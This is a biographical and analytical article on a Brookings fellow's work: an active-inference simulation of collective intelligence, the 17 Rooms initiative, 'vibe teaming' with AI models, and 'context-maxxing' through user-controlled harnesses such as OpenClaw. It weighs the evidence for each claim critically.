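The simulation placed two agents on a ring of 60 cells without giving them their positions. Each agent had two equally attractive targets, one shared with the other agent and one of its own. A chemical sensor gave each agent a yes-or-no signal, with "yes" more likely near food. On a perceptiveness scale from 0.01 to 0.99, agent A's sensor scored 0.99 and agent B's scored 0.05, which made it almost useless. Each agent could see the other's exact distance and the direction of its last move.

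Kaufmann and colleagues then added two abilities, separately and together. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, let B learn from A. B knew A's targets, so if A stopped moving, it was probably on one of them, and B could work out its own position from the distance between them. A setting called alterity, *α*, controlled how much B relied on this. For each cell, the model replaced the probability *q* suggested by the partner's behaviour with:

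*αq* + (1 − *α*) ÷ 60

At *α* = 0 every cell gets the same probability, so the partner has no influence. The researchers set *α* to 0.2 for B and left it at 0 for A, because B moved almost at random and A could learn little from it.

Goal alignment changed the agents' desires to the shared target plus (1 − *γ*) times the private one. The researchers used only two values, *γ* = 0, which weighted both targets equally, and *γ* = 1, which removed the private target.

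They ran each version 180 times, three times from every starting cell. To score the group, they imagined many copies of the pair, each on its own ring, and calculated a free energy for the collection from how close the agents came to the food.

| Version | Weak agent (B) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Slow and inaccurate | Poor |
| Theory of mind | Faster than baseline | No clear improvement |
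| Goal alignment | Slower than with theory of mind | Better than either version above |
| Both | Clear improvement | Best |

One run of the combined version shows how the abilities worked together. A found its position after 25 to 50 steps and soon settled on the shared target. B wandered until about step 150, when A's behaviour became clear enough for B to locate itself and head for the target too.

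Theory of mind alone made B better at reaching a target, but the group did no better because the agents still chose private targets about half the time. Goal alignment solved that problem but did not help B find its way to a target.

### From two agents to human teams

The design made a higher group score likely, because the score rewarded agents for reaching the shared target and full goal alignment removed the only alternative. It is more informative that theory of mind helped the group only once the agents had the same goal.

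The researchers' broadest claim, that collective intelligence had emerged from the agents' own interaction without outside manipulation, is harder to accept. The agents worked out their own movements, but the researchers assigned them a common goal and switched off their private ones. The researchers acknowledged that the shared goals came from outside and left the question of how such goals might develop to future work.

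Kaufmann and colleagues also argued that an agent needs a "goldilocks" level of theory of mind, because one that relies too heavily on its partner may copy the partner's mistakes. This is plausible, but the simulations did not demonstrate it. The paper reports results only for *α* = 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the last two produced similar patterns. The combined version showed a hint of the problem, as B ended up more certain of its position than A, the agent it had learned from. They thought this was probably an artefact of B repeatedly updating its beliefs while A stayed near the target.

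As a human example, they used basketball, where novice teams pay more attention to their own team-mates and expert teams pay more attention to the game around them. In the model's terms, a novice resembles B and gains from watching others, while an expert can rely more on direct perception. Social perceptiveness would then be most valuable among strangers in a laboratory and less valuable in an elite team. The simulation did not test this, because it had no pair of experts and no agent that improved with practice.

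Unlike the rugby players Taylor had studied, the agents could not talk, grow tired, trust each other or feel the "click" described in his doctoral research. Each agent also knew its partner's goals from the start. The model shows that two simple abilities can be enough to improve coordination in one artificial task, but not whether human teams work the same way or how much either ability matters to them.

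Kaufmann and colleagues described the work as exploratory, designed to generate ideas rather than test hypotheses. In the preprint they wrote that the results "establish" a causal link between individual and group behaviour, but in the journal version of *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* they wrote only that the results "suggest" one. *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*, a 2022 overview of related research, described the model as a potential "workbench" for simulating collective intelligence.

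## Work at Brookings since 2020

Taylor joined the Brookings Institution in 2020, the year his work on the ASIST programme ended. He lists himself as senior project manager for learning and innovation on 17 Rooms until 2022, and as a fellow in the Center for Sustainable Development since then. In August 2026 his Brookings profile listed the fellowship, his role as co-chair of 17 Rooms, and two visiting posts at the Australian National University, one in the College of Law, Governance and Policy and the other at the Asian Bureau of Economic Research. Since 2025 he has also been a fellow of the Public AI Network, which promotes AI as public infrastructure.

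### 17 Rooms

17 Rooms is based on the premise that no government, company or charity can end extreme poverty or protect ecosystems alone. Each small team, called a Room, first develops ideas and actions for its own Sustainable Development Goal. The Rooms then show each other their proposals, look for lessons they can share and, where it makes sense, agree to act together. Taylor calls this a "team of teams".

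For example, Homi Kharas, a Brookings economist, and Michael Faye, chief executive of the charity GiveDirectly, co-led a Room on extreme poverty. Its members included an economist from the University of Malawi, a professor from Northwestern University and a technology founder. Kharas, Faye and their colleagues published the Room's proposal as a commentary, *End of extreme poverty*.

Part of Taylor's first job was to work out what the organisers had learned from the method. According to his speaker biography for the UNGA76 Science Summit, held alongside the UN General Assembly in 2021, he was leading a track called 17 Rooms-X and writing up lessons from both that track and the global flagship. He later published work on how universities had used the method and, with Tony Pipa, a playbook for community foundations.

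17 Rooms clearly produces proposals, and some lead to more work, but there is little evidence of results beyond that. In 2023 a Room led by Cina Lawson and Rory Stewart proposed a global fund for digital cash transfers, and in 2025 Taylor, Kharas and John McArthur published a report on whether countries had the infrastructure to expand such transfers. But a proposal and a report don't show that money reached poor households. To show that the Room had an effect, someone would have to trace what governments and funders did afterwards and ask whether they would have done it anyway. Taylor himself has been cautious about this, saying that with the right infrastructure "it might be possible" to use small teams to achieve change across a society.

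In October 2026 Brookings published *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?*, which it presented as the work of a working group from the 17 Rooms initiative. Taylor co-chairs the initiative, but that does not mean he wrote the article.

### From rugby to the hidden profile

Taylor explained how he came to this work in a September 2025 interview, *Why humans matter most in the age of AI* (Ren, 2025). Junjie Ren works on communications at Brookings, so the questions were friendly. Taylor said he had been on "an endless search for the holy grail of team performance". As a player he had felt teams achieve things no member could have achieved alone, and had also been in teams that fell apart. In China he wanted to know whether models of group performance held across cultures, and he concluded that teams everywhere have a similar structure, though it takes different forms.

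He then began asking the same question about countries: "Where is the 'team' in Asia?" He said the DARPA project drew him into the technical side of AI and shaped his ideas about designing systems and policies to support groups.

Taylor simplified the order of events when he told Ren that his policy work in Australia followed his doctoral research. He joined the Asian Bureau of Economic Research in 2018 and finished the doctorate in 2019. He also called rugby "a controlled field experiment". Teams in different countries play by the same rules, which makes them easier to compare, but nobody controlled the differences in their training, money and experience.

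Taylor used the hidden profile task, a well-known experiment in social psychology, to connect sport with policy. In the task, a team of four to six people has to solve a puzzle, and each member has a piece of information that the others lack. The team can solve it only if everyone shares their piece.

Suppose four officials are choosing between two villages for a clinic. All four know that the northern village has a good road and an empty building. Each also knows one advantage of the southern village that the others do not: clean water, more children, a nurse who lives nearby, or a donor's offer to pay. If every advantage counts equally, each official sees two advantages in the north and one in the south, so without discussion all four would vote for the north. After sharing what they know, they would choose the south, by four advantages to two.

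Taylor believes that the same logic applies to policymaking bodies, digital networks and relations between countries. It fits some of these better than others, because the four officials all want the best site, whereas governments may withhold information because they want different outcomes. Taylor's simulation with Kaufmann and Gupta suggests the same difficulty, since an agent's ability to read its partner helped the pair only when both had the same goal.

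### Vibe teaming

In February 2025 the software engineer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and letting the model write the code. Taylor and Kershlin Krishna, a project manager at his centre, wondered whether people could do something similar together. They sat in front of a phone, talked for 20 minutes about a presentation they needed and gave the transcript to an AI model, which quickly produced a draft. After several weeks of such trials, Taylor and Krishna (2025), in *Vibe teaming*, described a method with four steps:

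1. The team holds a structured conversation about a shared goal, while software records and transcribes it.
2. A customised language model turns the transcript into a first draft.
3. Members of the team question the model and revise the draft with it.
4. The team meets again to find errors and gaps, and uses the transcript of that meeting to improve the draft.

They tried it with Kharas, who has worked on poverty for more than 40 years. They asked him what stood in the way of ending extreme poverty by 2030, why existing solutions had not worked, what a new strategy would cost, and who should pay.

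| Stage | People involved | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conversation | Kharas, Taylor, Krishna | 30 |
| First draft by the model | Krishna | 5 |
| Questioning the model and revising | Taylor, Krishna | 10 |
| Recorded review | Kharas, Taylor, Krishna | 15 |
| Final editing | Taylor, Krishna | 30 |

The strategy aimed to bring extreme poverty, then defined as living on less than $2.15 a day, below 3% of the world's population by 2030. Its estimated cost was $300–400 billion over five years, with 40% going to cash transfers and the rest to rural development, jobs, small businesses, and food and vaccines in fragile states. Devex's *What is vibe teaming* reported that the strategy also called for a global compact modelled on the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The team had the model turn the strategy into a commentary, which they edited and published as *Vibe teaming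 to end extreme poverty globally* (2025).

The 90 minutes in the table exclude preparation and later editing. Taylor and Krishna had already configured the model to follow a five-step process, from diagnosing the problem to scheduling the work, and the 17 Rooms team had spent time choosing the order of the questions. Kharas made further edits before publication. Taylor put the total at "90 minutes (or a few hours total)", which still seems fast for a document of this kind.

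The document's quality is harder to establish. Taylor called it "world-class" and "Brookings-grade", and told Ren that one Brookings colleague thought it compared favourably with anything the World Bank had published on the subject. These opinions come from people who made the document or work with those who did. Ren had also helped to review it. There was no comparison group either. Kharas alone might have written something as good in the same time, or the model might have produced much the same strategy from his published work, without any conversation.

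Taylor and Krishna acknowledged this, writing that they had not set out to benchmark the method or measure productivity gains. *Introducing vibe teaming* describes their findings as observational. They also noted that their team was experienced and had a supportive workplace, and that the method might work less well with larger groups, weaker facilitators or people in conflict. When Ren asked whether validation or expansion came next, Taylor said they were exploring both. He wanted to test whether vibe teaming improves collaboration and creativity compared with working alone or in other kinds of team. He said success would mean measuring whether AI had improved what a group knows together, what it pays attention to and how it reasons.

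The two were less careful in their 2026 paper on context-maxxing, where they wrote that their earlier work had shown an association with "notable increases in efficiency and quality of outputs". They cited the vibe teaming paper, which had measured neither efficiency nor quality.

There is better evidence for adding AI to teams in general. Taylor and Krishna cite Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues' *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble employees. Both individuals and teams produced better product briefs with AI, and teams with AI combined different perspectives better than teams without it. But the experiment did not test vibe teaming, so it cannot show that starting from a recorded conversation adds anything.

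The method has risks. Transcripts of frank conversations need protection, models tend to settle quickly on conventional answers, and people who leave drafting to AI may lose the ability to structure an argument. Taylor and Krishna suggested making one person responsible for the data and regularly checking drafts against dissenting evidence. Taylor conceded to Ren that some skills would decline, especially among younger staff, but thought that working with AI would become a skill in itself, "a bit like writing or reading".

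### Context-maxxing

Taylor and Krishna's next paper, *Context-maxxing*, was about who controls the information that people give to AI. Brookings published it on 6 May 2026, with funding from the Sloan Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation, Brookings's partner in 17 Rooms. Taylor and Krishna used AI models to help draft the paper, then revised it.

"Context" here means everything a user supplies to a model, including instructions, documents and specialist knowledge. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so other software, called a harness, has to load this material every time. With ChatGPT or Claude.ai, the company runs the harness and decides how it stores and assembles the user's context. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became very popular in January 2026, lets users keep the material in readable files on machines they control and connect it to models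 from different companies. Context-maxxing means using such a set-up to gain as much control over one's context as possible. The name is a play on "token-maxxing", some firms' practice of pushing employees to use as much AI as they can.

The purpose is cognitive agency, which Taylor and Krishna (2026) define in *Context-maxxing* as the capacity to think and act with AI in ways that support people's control, efficacy and mastery. Control is the ability to shape the information environment in which they do so, including what it stores and who has access. Efficacy is the ability to pursue goals and solve shared problems effectively. Mastery is the ability to learn and build lasting skills.

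Taylor and Krishna argue that AI companies have little reason to help customers take their context elsewhere, because the companies use it to improve their products. They also cite studies of people using ordinary chat interfaces, which found that those who had help from AI remembered less, gave up sooner and did worse afterwards on their own. In other studies, people's critical reasoning improved when prompts made them plan, reflect and evaluate. Taylor and Krishna infer that the effects of AI depend on how much control users have, and predict that people who control their own context will gain in cognitive agency.

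Taylor and Krishna each built such a system at Brookings. Each system took 20 to 25 hours to set up, with about $600 in model fees during that period. A coordinating AI agent passes a policy problem to other agents. Some develop a proposal by answering a standard set of questions, and others criticise it using a second set. Taylor and Krishna reported gains in control, efficiency and mastery but gave no measurements, and said a later paper would present findings.

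The most serious objection is that their evidence is about a different kind of control. The encouraging studies changed how people prompted a model but not who owned the files, and anyone can write a thoughtful prompt in ChatGPT. Someone with a private harness could own every file and still leave all the thinking to the agents, and the discouraging studies are a warning against that habit.

Taylor and Krishna concede that the experiments used standard commercial tools, and that disciplined users of those tools can also build up good instructions and files. In their view, context-maxxing also lets people inspect these materials, move them between models and keep them if they change supplier. Those are good reasons to want control, but they do not show that control protects a person's ability to think. Taylor and Krishna call for experiments that give people the same tasks on different systems,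 studies that follow users over time, and research on whole organisations.

Security is a more immediate problem. A harness that can read files and send email is an attractive target, and researchers have found many OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet with default settings. Taylor and Krishna recommend isolating the software, giving it as few permissions as possible and building in a way to shut it down. In *How to use generative AI without losing your mind*, their conversation with Ren, Krishna called security "a real trade-off", since customers can at least hold a commercial vendor to account for a breach. Users also have less control than the name suggests, because the harness still sends the selected context to an AI company unless the model runs on their own machine.

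Ren also asked whether the approach would help people who already have money and technical skills to pull further ahead. Taylor accepted that the barriers were real but said it was early days, and compared the work to studying Formula 1 cars to put their power steering and brakes into family sedans. He wants governments to make the technology easier to use through subsidies and common standards, including one that would let people move their context from one service to another. His answer depends on governments doing this. The paper's main example is China, where Shenzhen and Wuxi have offered support for OpenClaw, including computing subsidies of up to 5 million yuan.

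### Views on AI and its governance

Taylor argues that AI should amplify human collaboration. He told Ren in 2025 that public debate about AI had split in two. One side focuses on what the most advanced models can do and whether they will save humanity or take everyone's jobs, and the other on risks, rights and protecting people from harm. He argued that both leave out how people and AI could together solve problems that neither could solve alone.

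He supports this by pointing to the human work inside AI systems. Models learn from text people wrote, human raters help refine them, and user feedback improves them after release. In an article with Thomas Kehler, Sandy Pentland and Martin Reeves, he argued that AI is therefore a social technology, and that its design will determine whether it strengthens human agency or extracts value from it. Taylor thinks the coming decades could be the "hour" of collective intelligence, as the late twentieth century was the hour of economists in policymaking. He also told Ren that having a body is the most human thing about us and that shared physical practices help people connect, a view that reflects his experience as an athlete.

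Taylor's argument is more convincing about public debate than about research. His own papers draw on established fields that study how people and computers work together, so specialists have not ignored the question. Better collaboration also does not remove the concerns of people who focus on risk, because a team that works well with AI can still use it for harm. Taylor and Krishna acknowledge in the 2026 paper that safely evaluating, monitoring and constraining increasingly powerful models remain separate questions.

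His policy proposals mostly concern work. In the 2026 interview, he suggested standards that would let workers take their context with them and receive credit for it, disclosure of what companies invest in helping staff adapt, and incentives for firms that use AI to extend human expertise. He argued that companies would also benefit, because workers who keep some control would have more reason to share what they know.

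Taylor has also argued that Asian countries should cooperate on governing AI, a subject that connects his work in Canberra and Washington. He published *Everyone wins with better Asian AI governance* in 2023, a paper with Shiro Armstrong on multilateral governance of AI and the digital economy in 2024, and *Asia needs an AI third way*, with J. Tan, in 2025. In his earlier work on trade and security, he similarly looked for ways to cooperate that would serve each country's interests at least as well as acting alone.
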